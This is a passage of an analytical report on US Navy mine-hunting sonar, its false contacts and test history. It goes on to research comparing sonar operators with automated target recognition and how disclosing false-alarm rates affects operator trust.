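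It is unclear how much effort the duplicates wasted, because DOT&E did not break down the neutraliser launches by cause. Its 2015 report on the Littoral Combat Ship records that helicopter crews launched 107 inert neutralisers at 66 targets. Some of the 41 extra launches may have been return visits to mines already dealt with. But the neutralisers also repeatedly lost their fibre-optic link to the helicopter, which spoiled attack runs and could require a second attempt.

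### Sonar, software and training

DOT&E gave different explanations for the different errors. In 2006 it wrote that operator training and a system deficiency may have caused the high false classification density. In 2013 and 2015 it attributed the excessive density and the depth errors to the AN/AQS-20A, without mentioning training. The Navy's long-term remedy was a better sonar, which it hoped would classify more objects correctly and locate them more accurately. For the duplicates, DOT&E recommended that the Navy consider improving its post-mission analysis, contact management software and training, but did not say how much each had contributed to the problem.

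The operators who reviewed the recordings may also have contributed to the false contacts, although DOT&E's later reports blamed the sonar. Operators decided which contacts to mark, so a cautious crew would have produced a higher contact density than a selective one from the same recordings. Testers could have separated the operators' effect from the sonar's by giving the same recordings to several crews, or by comparing newly trained operators with experienced ones. The public reports describe no such comparison.

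DOT&E's published results also do not show whether sailors became tired of false contacts or stopped believing in real ones. DOT&E did not publish how long operators spent on each contact, how many real mines they rejected, or whether their performance changed over a long session. The duplicates are the nearest thing to evidence about trust. The crew complied with a bad output by acting on a list that was supposed to contain each object only once but did not, though DOT&E did not report whether anyone aboard suspected that they had been to the same mine before.

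### The airborne laser system

The Navy's Airborne Laser Mine Detection System had a similar problem. It hangs from a helicopter and searches for mines near the surface, where a towed sonar may miss them. According to DOT&E's 2015 report on the Littoral Combat Ship, the system produced many false classifications in some conditions. Crews then had to wait for better conditions or fly more passes to reduce the number. In favourable conditions, a new multi-pass tactic brought false classifications within the Navy's limits, but searching and identification took longer.

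Repetition therefore helped both systems in some conditions, but neither result shows that it is reliable in poor conditions. The conditions in which the laser produced the most false contacts were also a reason to stop searching, but a navy that has to open a strait quickly may be unable to wait for them to improve.

The laser also missed mines. It did not meet the Navy's detection and classification requirements at all depths, or its requirement for average performance in all conditions. According to DOT&E, if the system and its operator find a smaller share of the mines than the fleet's planning tools predict, the commander will probably underestimate the remaining danger to ships passing through.

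Suppose a search finds seven mines and the planning tool assumes the system detects 90% of mines. The commander would estimate that there were about eight mines and that fewer than one remains. If the system really detects 70%, the best estimate is ten, with three still in the water. The commander would be too confident that the areas without flags are clear, even if the operators had examined every flag perfectly. This misplaced reliance would come from the detection rate assumed in the planning tool.

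DOT&E suggested that the Navy might also have to sweep the area to allow for this uncertainty. But the Navy did not plan to equip the ship with the necessary mechanical sweeping gear.

DOT&E later recorded that the Navy fielded the laser system and the airborne neutralisers in 2016 without the initial operational testing that normally comes first. According to Defense Daily's *DoD IG*, the Pentagon's Inspector General found that the Navy had improperly declared both systems ready for initial use, along with a third that searches for mines on beaches. The commander's problem with residual risk remained because nobody had collected enough data to correct the planners' assumptions.

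### From cancellation to the AN/AQS-20C

Poor reliability, more than false contacts, led to the end of the Remote Minehunting System. The vehicle failed about once every 18 hours of operation during the 2015 evaluation, and an independent review team recommended that the Navy stop buying it. DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2016 confirms the cancellation. Its list of the main faults in the ship's mine-hunting equipment includes unreliable systems, short communications range and limited performance outside benign conditions. The list doesn't mention false classifications, and the report refers readers to a classified report of June 2016 for more detail.

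The Navy kept developing the sonar after the vehicle program ended. It had begun testing an improved version, the AN/AQS-20B, in December 2014, but within weeks decided it was not mature enough and went back to the AN/AQS-20A for the 2015 evaluation. The Navy then turned to the AN/AQS-20C, which has a better forward-looking sonar and new side-looking synthetic aperture sonars. An unmanned surface boat now tows it. Shephard Media's *US Navy's AN/AQS-20C completes developmental testing* reports that the sonar completed 12 missions on four test ranges in Florida by February 2019. Such tests check whether equipment meets its technical specifications, not how many false contacts a fleet crew will produce with it in unfamiliar water.

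Operational tests followed in August and September 2022, from a ship and from the shore. DOT&E's fiscal year 2023 article, *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)*, reports that some of the events did not follow the approved test plan, so more testing was necessary. DOT&E asked the Navy to identify and correct all the software failures seen in the tests, then retest the sonar in conditions representative of real operations. It did not say what the failures were or whether any affected how contacts were marked. Operators can still analyse the recorded data after the boat returns, much as they did with the older system.

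The Navy described the same period more favourably. NAVSEA, the command responsible for the Navy's ships and their equipment, called the 2022 testing "rigorous" and said that on 31 March 2023 the full set of mine-hunting equipment had reached initial operational capability, the Navy's formal declaration that a system is ready for its first use. DOT&E's fiscal year 2023 article on the ship, *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, states that initial operational testing was not complete at that point and that the Navy intended to decide on full-rate production of the sonar in the following fiscal year, once testing was over. But DOT&E's article of the same title for the next year reports that the Navy had already authorised full-rate production in fiscal year 2023.

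The Navy carried out no operational tests of the ship with its mine-hunting equipment in fiscal years 2024 or 2025. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified that the ships, together with other remaining mine-clearance forces, could replace the older minehunters and helicopters in the Middle East. According to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* for fiscal year 2025, the programme office does not intend to complete the evaluations of the laser system, the neutralisers and resistance to cyberattack needed to finish initial testing. The Navy has supplied some data from the fleet's use of the laser and the neutralisers, but DOT&E judged them insufficient to determine whether the equipment is effective. DOT&E also reports that the Navy is working to improve post-mission analysis, but does not describe the improvements.

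In a rare public remark about false contacts in the newer equipment, Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University's Taiwan Security Monitor, told Military Times (*The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East*, 2026) that the systems had detected both more and fewer mines than were there during tests in clear water off southern California. This would mean that both false contacts and misses persisted after the change of sonar. But Connell gave no numbers and did not say which sensor was at fault, so his account is only weak evidence about the AN/AQS-20C. Mike Sparks, a retired captain who once commanded a minesweeper, told the same outlet that he had been sceptical of the new equipment but now expected it to succeed.

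DOT&E planned to report its findings on the AN/AQS-20C's effectiveness in a classified report after initial testing. The public articles for 2023 to 2025 do not give the sonar's false classification density, the share of mines it found or the number of passes it needs. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the new sonar has solved the problem that pruning was meant to solve, or whether its operators face a longer list of contacts than before.

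The effect on the operators is just as hard to judge, because DOT&E has published no survey of workload, fatigue or frustration among the sailors who review the AN/AQS-20C's recordings. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, performing the director's duties, wrote that the spread of AI made it more critical than ever to measure all three in people using military systems, and that surveys are often the only way to do so.

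## Sonar operators and software compared on the same seabed images

Researchers can measure people and software separately by giving both the same recorded images and scoring their answers against a list of what was on the seabed. DOT&E's public reports did not separate the two. The results of such tests depend heavily on which images, people and seabed the researchers choose.

### A human benchmark

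In 2005 the mine-hunting researchers Kessel and Myers proposed unaided human performance as the natural benchmark for ATR. A navy that knows how well its operators do without software can estimate what it would gain or lose by switching to software or combining the two. Kessel and Myers used real side-scan images of 234 mine-like man-made objects, all placed on the seabed for the purpose, and 105 pieces of natural clutter. They averaged the performance of ten people into one ROC curve, then compared that curve with the performance of an algorithm for telling man-made objects from natural ones.

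Targets made up 69% of the objects in the library, a much higher share than in a real search. A reviewer who accepted 90% of the targets and 10% of the clutter would have a PPV of 95% in the library. In the earlier invented survey, with 10 mines and 5,000 pieces of clutter, the same rates would give 9 mines and 500 false alarms, a PPV of 1.8%. An ROC curve does not depend on the mix of objects as long as people judge each object the same way whatever the mix. But someone who has just seen targets in two images out of three may judge the next image differently from someone who has seen only rocks all day.

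A sample of 105 natural objects is also too small to give a precise false alarm rate. If a reviewer wrongly accepted about 10% of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%, or about 280 to 860 false alarms in the invented survey. The library is therefore better for comparing two detectors than for predicting how many false alarms either would produce at sea.

### Man-made or mine-like

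In *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, a 2011 report for Canada's defence research agency, Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues wrote that sonar operators have low trust in ATR and regard it as more of a burden than an aid because it produces so many false alarms. They cite only papers by Kessel for this, one written with Myers, so the account comes from a very small group of researchers. They add that the agency was trying to improve both the algorithm and the way operators used it.

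Kessel had also studied software that marks regions of interest, which are places that deserve a look but aren't necessarily mines. Flat sand or mud looks grainy in a sonar image because of speckle, a random variation in brightness from pixel to pixel. A method Kessel published in 2002 tests whether speckle alone could explain the variation in a patch of seabed. If it could, the software treats the patch as empty; otherwise, it marks the patch as a region of interest. Such a test still marks some empty patches by chance. At a 1% error rate, a survey with 100,000 empty patches would give the operator 1,000 regions with nothing in them.

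Another of Kessel's methods used texture to separate man-made objects from natural ones, and Kessel considered the merits of having software report man-made objects in general instead of mines. An oil drum would then count as a correct detection, but somebody would still have to check it. Such objects are especially common in harbours. Barrett (2008), in *Development of a Human Performance Model*, describes steel drums, refrigerators and cars that have accumulated on port bottoms over decades and could add days or weeks to a clearance.

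Such a change might still improve trust, because an operator can understand why the software marked a drum, whereas a marked sand ripple just looks like a mistake.

### Differences between operators

Kessel and Myers averaged the results of ten people, who may have differed widely. Barrett, then a US Navy lieutenant, found large differences between people while trying to work out how good change detection software would have to be to outperform them. Change detection means comparing a new survey of a harbour with an old one, so crews can concentrate on objects that have appeared since.

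Barrett showed participants ten pairs of side-scan images. The second image in each pair contained two extra objects, such as a square lobster pot, and the participants had to find them. The pairs differed in the amount of clutter, the size of the objects, and the sonar's height and direction of travel. A statistical model using only these physical conditions gave rough predictions. The predictions improved greatly when Barrett added each participant's identity and the order in which they worked through the images. The order might matter because people improve with practice or tire.

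The study did not test any software, and the prevalence of targets was artificial. Every pair contained two new objects, so the participants, unlike an operator checking a harbour after a vague threat, always knew there was something to find.

Averaging the results of operators who differ in strictness can also distort a comparison with software. Suppose two operators both have a sensitivity (d′) of 2. One is lenient, with 98% hits and 50% false alarms, while the other is strict, with 50% hits and 2% false alarms. Averaging their rates gives 74% hits and 26% false alarms, a d′ of only about 1.3. Software with a d′ of 1.5 would appear to beat the average operator despite being worse than both. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each operator's sensitivity with the software's before averaging.

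### Neural networks and operators

By 2020 researchers were claiming that neural networks could classify sonar images as well as human experts. Guerneve and Mignotte, in *Expect the Unexpected*, cite earlier work showing that algorithms could potentially beat expert operators at detecting man-made objects. They add that deep neural networks, which learn image features from large sets of examples, have replaced most methods that relied on hand-tuned descriptions of a target.

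In *Binary classification of mine-like-objects within side scan sonar images*, Chacko and Grabert (2024) trained a neural network to decide whether an image contained a mine-like object, tested it on a separate set of images, and gave the same task to an experienced operator. The network had a higher false positive rate than the operator but classified each image in a fraction of a second. Its performance appeared to improve with more and better training images.

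The higher false positive rate does not prove that the network was worse at recognising mines. A network with 95% hits and 20% false alarms would have the same d′, about 2.5, as an operator with 80% hits and 5% false alarms. Chacko and Grabert describe their network as "more liberal", so a higher threshold might have brought its false positives down to the operator's level. The comparison also included only one operator, so it cannot show whether the network would have produced more false alarms than most operators.

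Testing on separate images is important because software can learn the peculiarities of the seabed in its training images. A fair comparison would also use a seabed new to the operators.

In *Advanced Autonomy for UUV Based SAS*, Todd, Rodriguez Pinto and colleagues (2023) claim more broadly that systems with automated object recognition reduce operators' workload while retaining accuracy. A navy would need to know the hit rate to act on this claim, because overall accuracy is not very informative when mines are rare.

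### Apparent reliability

Operators on a real search do not have the researchers' list of correct answers, so they have to judge the software by the errors they notice. Kessel called this impression the software's apparent reliability. It can differ from its true reliability because operators make errors too.

Suppose an operator classifies 80% of contacts correctly and treats every disagreement with the software as the software's mistake. A perfect program would then seem to be right only 80% of the time. A program that made exactly the same mistakes as the operator would seem perfect, although it too was wrong about one contact in five. If the two make their errors independently, the share of contacts on which they agree is

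apparent reliability = (a × h) + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

where a is the software's accuracy and h is the operator's. With a at 90% and h at 80%, the software seems to be right 74% of the time. Operators can therefore underrate good software when its errors are unlike their own, and overrate poor software when both are fooled by the same rocks.

Obvious software errors can also mislead the operator. The echo from the sea surface can leave a line of saturated pixels in a sonar image, and ATR programs often mark parts of it as targets, though any trained operator can see that it is not a mine. An operator who sees this mistake all day may conclude that the software is bad at recognising mines, but the mistake is little evidence of how well it recognises a half-buried cylinder. Engineers can remove many of these false alarms before the operator sees them. In one test, a program for tracing the line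 found it in 199 of 220 images.

People's estimates of reliability also change as they work. Researchers fitted several learning models to judgements by 240 people who received automated advice in a maritime classification task. The best model was a form of the delta rule, in which people adjust their estimate according to how far each outcome differs from what they expected. In its simplest form, the rule is

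new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. An operator who initially estimates the aid's reliability at 90% and has a learning rate of 0.1 would lower that estimate to 81% after one false alarm and to 31% after ten in a row. In the study's best model, the learning rate also depended on how changeable the aid's reliability was, and people differed considerably in how they learned. Operators can learn this way only if they find out whether the advice was right, which after a sonar survey may happen for some flagged objects but almost never for a mine that the software failed to flag.

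Setter, Marciano and NormanHovev (2007) gave 12 expert analysts of radar images simulated ATR systems whose marks were correct at different rates, and compared each with a similar task without ATR. A more reliable system raised the analysts' hit rate but also their false alarm rate, probably because they complied more readily with all its marks, including the wrong ones. Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts valid assessments of a system's reliability.

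A probability analysis by Mullin and Cohen (2013) suggests that an overall reliability figure may not be enough. They found that considering a fallible aid's advice case by case is counterproductive unless the user can tell when the aid, or the user alone, is likely to be wrong. For example, suppose the software classifies 85% of contacts correctly and the operator 70%. An operator who follows the software in a random half of their disagreements will classify 77.5% correctly, and would do better by always following it.

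O'Donnell, Pate and Cook (2022) point out in *Imaging sonar performance estimation* that most ATR algorithms cannot assess their own performance or warn people when not to trust the results. They also report that performance falls, sometimes significantly, when the sediment or other conditions change. An operator who can see the type of seabed therefore has some idea of when the software is likely to fail.

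### The same threshold on sand and rock

Rough seabed can cause both more false alarms and more misses. *Structural Prior Driven Regularized Deep Learning for Sonar Image Classification* (2020) explains that a real target's orientation, its burial depth or the shape of the surrounding seabed can make it hard to see. A ripple can be mistaken for a mine, and its shadow may also hide part of a real one.

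In signal detection terms, the clutter's scores rise and the mines' scores fall, so d′ shrinks. The table continues the invented survey, which had 100 pieces of clutter per square kilometre. The rough seabed has 400 per square kilometre, the clutter's average score is half a standard deviation higher, and the mines' average score is half a standard deviation lower.

| | Smooth sand | Rough seabed, same threshold | Rough seabed, higher threshold |
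|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 69% | 27% |
| False alarm rate | 6.7% | 16% | 1.7% |
| False alarms per square km | 7 | 63 | 7 |

At the same threshold, the software produces about nine times as many false alarms per square kilometre on the rough seabed as on smooth sand. Raising the threshold enough to bring false alarms back down to the smooth-sand rate reduces the hit rate from 69% to 27%. Because the number of false alarms would be the same, the operator might assume that the software was working as well as it did on smooth sand.

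Terrain can also affect trust after the vehicle has moved on. An operator who has just rejected fifty boulders the software flagged may still distrust it over smooth sand, where a flagged object is much more likely to be a mine. Reporting the software's expected performance for each type of seabed would help prevent this.

Software can use the terrain to reject some false alarms itself. In one test, researchers trained a neural network to filter a detector's marks according to the surrounding seabed. The network cut the detector's false alarm rate by 70% at a hit rate of 85%.

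*Measuring Human Assessed Complexity in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (2018) reports that operators struggle to explain what makes a seabed image complex for mine hunting. The study therefore had operators compare images in pairs and choose the more complex one, or call them equal. The Elo system, which ranks chess players by their results against one another, produced a plausible ranking from the answers, although the operators partly disagreed about which conditions were the most complex.

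Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, measured difficulty by inserting simulated objects into real or simulated side-scan images. Their program estimates the height of the seabed, places a 3D model of an object on it and calculates the echoes. A neural network then makes the result look more realistic. The ATR software searches the altered image, and the program records which inserted objects the software finds. Repeating this with objects in other places produces a map of the software's hit rate across the seabed. The process takes between half a second and a minute for an image made from 1,000 sonar pulses, so an underwater vehicle can run it during a mission.

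In an example with marine growth in one half of the image and flat seabed in the other, the software found fewer objects among the growth. It also did worse at longer range, where shadows covered more of the seabed. The map gives operators an estimate they rarely have of how much to rely on the absence of flags in a particular place. But its accuracy depends on how closely the simulated objects resemble real mines. If the simulated objects are easier to find than real mines, the map will make operators too confident. Guerneve and colleagues work for SeeByte, which develops software for such missions. They did not publish false alarm counts for each type of terrain.

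### Dividing the images

To find the best use of operators' limited time, Williams and colleagues tried several divisions of labour on images from a mine-search exercise. They argue that navies could adopt their strategies immediately, with little cost or risk, and potentially improve performance significantly.

To compare such divisions in the invented survey, suppose an operator takes one minute per object, accepts 90% of the mines and 5% of the clutter, and makes errors that are independent of the software's.

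| Division of labour | Operator time | Mines found, out of 10 | Clutter still called mine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, threshold 1.5 | none | 8.4 | 334 |
| Operator checks flags, threshold 1.5 | 5.7 hours | 7.6 | 17 |
| Operator checks flags, threshold 0.5 | 26 hours | 8.8 | 77 |
| Operator checks every object | 84 hours | 9.0 | 250 |

At the same threshold, adding the operator means that about one fewer mine is found, but divers or vehicles make over 300 fewer unnecessary visits. In the last 58 hours of work, the operator finds only 0.2 more mines on average and leaves more clutter on the list, because the operator has to judge thousands of objects that the software would have rejected.

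Letting the software accept its highest-scoring objects without review would save the operator only about three minutes, because only about three objects in the invented survey score above 3.5. Nearly all the time savings come from letting the software reject objects, which is also how a filter arrangement misses mines.

In *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects* (2016), Barngrover, Althoff and colleagues in San Diego tried a much faster form of human review to reduce the long hours that experts spend searching side-scan images. According to R&D World's *Computer scientists speed up mine detection*, people looked at 3,400 small pieces of sonar images for a fifth of a second each, about 11 minutes in total. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and algorithms used the signals to determine whether they had seen anything of interest.

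All the participants did better when software had screened the images first than when they saw the full set. Some also did better than the software alone, which implies that for the others, adding a human stage brought no improvement over the software. The participants may have improved partly because screening raises the share of images that contain targets. The result is encouraging for short sessions, but 11 minutes of viewing cannot show how people would perform after hours of review.

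Two studies on the Belgian Continental Shelf took account of the seabed when dividing the work between operators and software. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* used side-scan and synthetic aperture images from real mine countermeasures exercises between two sandbanks. It mapped seabed difficulty using lacunarity, which measures how unevenly the gaps in a texture are spread. Lopera Tellez (2019), in *Underwater threat recognition*, also considered image resolution, grouping images by whether their pixels were up to 5 centimetres across, between 5 and 10 centimetres, or larger than 10. A two-metre cylinder is 40 pixels long at 5 centimetres per pixel and 20 at 10 centimetres.

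Both studies concluded that people and software can complement each other. For example, suppose a fifth of the seabed is rippled and mines are spread evenly. The software finds 95% of the mines on smooth sand and 60% among the ripples, while an operator also finds 95% on smooth sand but 80% among the ripples. The software alone would find 88% of all the mines. Having the operator check the images of rippled seabed instead would raise this to 92%. If an enemy had put half the mines among the ripples, the improvement would be greater, from 77.5% to 87.5%.

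However, the operator should not always get the hardest images. If both the operator and the software find only 30% of the mines in an area, the operator's time is better spent elsewhere. Kessel's work on image resolution suggests this might happen when recognising a target depends on outlining its features and the target covers only a few noisy pixels. Neither people nor complex programs have a clear advantage in that case, so a closer or sharper image would help more than a second opinion.

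Dividing images by terrain also changes how trust can fail. Operators who receive only images of rough seabed do not have to sort the software's false alarms there, so the cry-wolf effect is less likely to develop. But nobody checks the smooth areas, so the navy has to rely on the software when it flags nothing. Occasionally giving operators images of a smooth area with known dummy targets would test whether that reliance is justified.

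The exercises in these studies were closer to real searches than Kessel and Myers's library was, because the images covered ordinary seabed with its natural clutter. They still did not reproduce how often mines appear in a wartime search, since organisers decide how many targets to put in an exercise area. Operators also generally know that there are some to find.

The vehicle can instead survey the difficult areas again. Guerneve and colleagues connected their difficulty map to SeeByte's mission-planning software, which sends the vehicle back over the low-scoring areas at the end of its survey. They found that difficulty depends on the sonar's viewing direction, so a complete map from side-scan data needs two passes at right angles. A mine hidden behind a ripple on one pass may be visible on the other. Returning to these areas takes more vehicle time and gives the operator more images to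 review, as the US Navy's repeated passes did, but the extra work is limited to the places where the software is most likely to miss a mine.

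## An experiment on telling operators the false alarm rate

When operators cannot check the software's results at sea, the simplest way for them to learn about its errors is to be told. Knocton and colleagues tested this in a simulated mine hunt at Dalhousie University in Canada. They told half the participants the software's false alarm rate and left the other half to form their own impression. Knocton's master's thesis, *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System* (2020), covers the same experiment.

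### Seventy novices and an adjustable aid

The 70 participants had an average age of 20 and no experience of mine hunting. Each played a naval commander about to sail into uncharted waters. They looked at sonar images one at a time and clicked either on a mine or on a box labelled "NO MINE". The mines were synthetic. For each one, the researchers measured the noise in a seabed image, applied it to an ideal template of a mine and inserted the result, so that the highlight and shadow would look right in the scene.

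After a training block, participants worked through two blocks of 50 images without the aid and two blocks of 100 with it. Half the images in every block contained a mine. The aid had a d′ of about 2 and classified 83% of the images correctly in both aided blocks, but the researchers changed its threshold between them. At the low false alarm setting, it missed 11 of the 50 mines (22%) and gave false alarms on 6 of the 50 empty images (12%). At the high false alarm setting, it missed 5 mines (10%) and gave 12 false alarms (24%). Half the participants began with each setting.

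All participants heard that the aid made mistakes and that the number of false alarms it gave could be adjusted. Only the informed group heard which setting was in use. Before each aided block, they learned from a script that their commander had set the device's sensitivity high or low, that they should expect false alarms on 24% or 12% of the trials, respectively, and that the setting also affected how many mines the device detected.

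The script overstated the false alarms. The rates of 24% and 12% applied only to the empty images, which made up half of each block, so false alarms occurred on 12% and 6% of all trials. The script printed in the paper also has the aid detecting "fewer" mines at the high setting, although it detected more. This error may be only in the printed version, not in what the participants heard.

### Following the aid, but not far enough

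The participants who did not know the false alarm rate became more willing to report a mine when the aid did. Knocton and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 is neutral and higher numbers mean more reluctance to report a mine. The uninformed group averaged 1.12 at the low setting and 1.01 at the high setting. The informed group averaged 1.12 and 1.09, which was not a significant difference.

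Mines were equally common in both blocks, so the researchers suggest that the uninformed participants showed automation bias. Signal detection theory gives this some support. An ideal user with a d′ of 2, whose errors were independent of the aid's, would give its flags less weight at the high setting and its silences more. This user would find about 90% of the mines at the low setting and 91% at the high one, and would shift by only about 0.05 on the researchers' scale. The uninformed group shifted by 0.11, about twice as much, but the difference is small for groups of 35.

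The aid did not improve participants' accuracy. They judged 70% of the images correctly in the first unaided block and 84% in the second, compared with 81% with the aid at the low setting and 82% at the high setting. Their sensitivity and their confidence in their own ability were both significantly lower at the high setting than in the second unaided block. Knowing the false alarm rate did not significantly affect either.

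A person who is right 84% of the time and an aid that is right 83% of the time should do better together than either does alone. The ideal user described above would reach about 90%. These participants did slightly worse than the aid would have done without them. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes this as a familiar result with alarms, possibly because people trust the aid too little or have too much confidence in themselves.

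The published averages suggest that participants rejected many correct flags. At the high setting, an accuracy of 82% and a response bias of about 1.05 imply that a typical participant found about 65% of the mines and reported one in only about 1% of the empty images. The aid had drawn a rectangle around 90% of the mines, so participants must have rejected more than a quarter of the mines it marked. This rough calculation from group averages is hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion that participants at the high setting may have relied on the aid alone, because someone who did that would have found 90% of the mines and reported one in 24% of the empty images. It seems more likely that the uninformed participants relied on the aid a little more when it flagged more, but still accepted too few of its flags.

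### What happened to trust

Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each aided block. The informed group trusted the aid more (p = 0.04), though group membership accounted for only about 6% of the variation in trust between people. The aid's false alarm rate had no significant effect on trust, and its effect did not differ significantly between the groups.

In their conclusion, however, Knocton and colleagues write that when users did not know the false alarm rate, the number of false alarms "reduced their trust in the system". Their test does not show this. The uninformed group trusted the aid less than the informed group did, but its trust was not significantly lower at a 24% false alarm rate than at 12%. They also contradict the claim in the next sentence of the conclusion, where they write that the change in response bias did not affect trust. The claim does not appear in the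 paper's abstract or in the findings in the abstract of Knocton's thesis. Anyone who relied on the conclusion alone might wrongly cite the experiment as evidence that false alarms erode trust in mine-hunting software.

The experiment is not good evidence that false alarms are harmless either. In a block of 100 images, the high setting produced six more false alarms and six fewer misses than the low setting, so the aid made 17 mistakes at both settings. The researchers had expected the extra false alarms to damage trust, but novices may not have recognised them as errors, and a difference of six is easy to overlook.

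The informed group trusted the aid more but was no more accurate than the others, so its trust was not necessarily better judged. Its members had also heard the false alarm rate, the reason for it, and that a commander had chosen the setting deliberately, any of which might have made the aid seem more trustworthy. To find out whether the rate itself mattered, the researchers would have needed a third group who heard that the commander had chosen the setting but not what the rate was.

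### The same aid at sea

The participants had good reason to believe the aid's flags, because half the images contained a mine. The table shows how the same aid would perform in the invented survey, with 10 mines among 5,000 pieces of clutter, if its error rates per object equaled its error rates per image in the experiment.

| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 12% | 24% |
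| Miss rate | 22% | 10% |
| PPV in the experiment | 87% | 79% |
| PPV in the survey | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Flags in the survey | about 608 | about 1,209 |
| Unflagged items that were mines, in the experiment | 20% | 12% |
| Unflagged objects that are mines, in the survey | 0.05% | 0.03% |

The artificially high share of targets inflated the PPV, as it did in Kessel and Myers's image library. It also gave participants a strong reason to examine unflagged images, since between one in nine and one in five of those contained a mine. An operator in the survey would have far less reason to do so.

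The experiment therefore cannot show how much real operators would trust such an aid, or whether a disclosed false alarm rate would steady their judgement. Its participants saw 18 false alarms in the session. At the low setting in the survey, an operator would see 600, with eight mines among them. Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect had little chance to develop in the laboratory, and a script that raised trust after six false alarms might not raise it for an operator who has just rejected two hundred in a row.

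Practice also makes the results harder to interpret. Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points between the two unaided blocks, far more than any difference the aid made. The researchers varied the order of the two aided settings, which evens out the effect of practice between them. They did not do this for the unaided blocks, so any difference between aided and unaided work may partly reflect practice or fatigue.

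Trained operators might respond differently. Knocton and colleagues point out that experts would quickly spot errors that novices mistake for correct answers. Experts might then reject more false alarms and gain more from the aid, but they would also notice how many false alarms it produced and might come to trust it less than the students did.

### Judging an aid without knowing the answers

The participants learned whether they were right only during training, so in the main blocks the uninformed group had no sure way to tell a false alarm from a hit. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice over repeated conversations and adjusted their reliance to its quality only when they received explicit feedback on the correct answers. The lack of feedback might explain why the false alarm rate had so little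 effect on trust in the mine experiment, although the constant 83% accuracy is an equally good explanation.

Later work at Dalhousie varied the accuracy itself. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people judged which of two colours was more common in an image, with help from an automated recommendation. Trust fell when the aid's reliability dropped from 100% to 50% over 300 trials, but it also fell when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. It grew only in a group whose aid started at 70%. The researchers conclude that trust is hard to regain after people have used an unreliable system, and they advise against introducing a system before it is good enough.

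This would be a reason for a navy not to send half-trained software to sea in the hope that operators will trust it more as it improves. However, the group's next study did not fully replicate the finding. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used the same kind of task and the same range of reliability with 80 people, and trust did not change significantly in either direction. One difference was that participants gave their own answer before seeing the aid's and then decided whether to change it, which let the researchers count how often people switched to agree with the aid.

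People did tend to switch more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse, although only the difference between the two trends was significant. Their reported trust was thus a poor guide to their behavior. In the mine experiment, too, the aid's setting changed the uninformed group's answers but did not significantly affect their trust scores. A navy that surveys its operators about their trust in ATR will therefore also need to record which flags they accept.

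### Which number to disclose

Operators need to know the PPV, the share of flags that are mines, which is hard to work out from a false alarm rate. They have to combine the false alarm rate with the hit rate and the prevalence of mines using Bayes' rule, which people do badly. An operator who hears "12% false alarms" may well conclude that 88% of the flags are mines. That would have been almost right in the experiment, but in the survey only 1.3% of the flags are mines.

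*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of describing a detector's reliability to its users. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones level while watching for a person in the drones' photographs. They could see only one of the two tasks' displays at a time. A detector sounded an alarm when it recognised a threat, and 30% of the trials contained one. One group was told the detector's overall accuracy, and another was told its hit rate and correct rejection rate, which is 100% minus the false alarm rate. The third was told its predictive values, which are the share of alarms that were correct (the PPV) and the share of silences that were correct.

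With the less reliable of two detectors, students who knew the predictive values did not check 84% of the trials without an alarm, compared with 47% for those who knew the overall accuracy and 38% for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. This last group had the lowest total scores, because unnecessary checks took time away from steering. The type of information did not significantly affect trust, how often students accepted an alarm without checking, or how well they detected threats. Du and colleagues recommend against presenting hit and correct rejection rates alone, and the false alarm rate in the mine experiment is the same kind of figure.

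Knocton and colleagues also propose testing the effect of telling operators the PPV. A navy would have trouble calculating it, because it depends on the number of mines, which the search is meant to find out. At the low setting in the invented survey, the PPV would be 0.1% with one mine and about 12% with a hundred. An officer could give operators only a range, and revise it as the crew identified contacts.

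The negative predictive value is riskier to disclose. In the survey it would be 99.95% at the low setting, and an operator who heard that might stop looking at unmarked seabed, even though two of the ten mines would be there. A missed mine can sink a ship, whereas a missed threat in the game used by Du and colleagues lost a player at most five points, half of what the player could earn by steering well in the same trial. More reliance therefore counted as an improvement in their study.

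Counts might convey this better than percentages, since Du and colleagues cite research showing that people reason more accurately with counts. An officer could tell the operators that about 600 objects would be flagged, of which eight would be mines, and that two more mines would have no flag. The counts give the same information as the percentages, but they show the missed mines, which are hidden when a percentage is rounded to 100%. None of these experiments tested such a briefing on sonar operators.

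A blunter approach is to warn people that the aid makes mistakes. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested this with untrained participants searching mammograms for inserted cancers, with red boxes as cues. Participants who read a one-sentence warning performed no differently from those who read a sentence of praise. In a second experiment, the researchers told one group that the cues were often incorrect and added, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". When a cue was wrong, this group missed fewer cancers and gave fewer false alarms than a group told to use the cues. They found as many of the correctly cued cancers as the other group, but the wrong cues still influenced them.

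Half the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When Kunar and Watson reduced the share to 10%, only about one cue in five was correct, and the strong warning still cut false alarms but no longer reduced missed cancers. Mines make up 0.2% of the objects in the invented survey, which is far closer to the 10% experiment. Both later experiments compared a warning with encouragement to rely on the cues and had no neutral group, so the encouragement may account for part of the difference.

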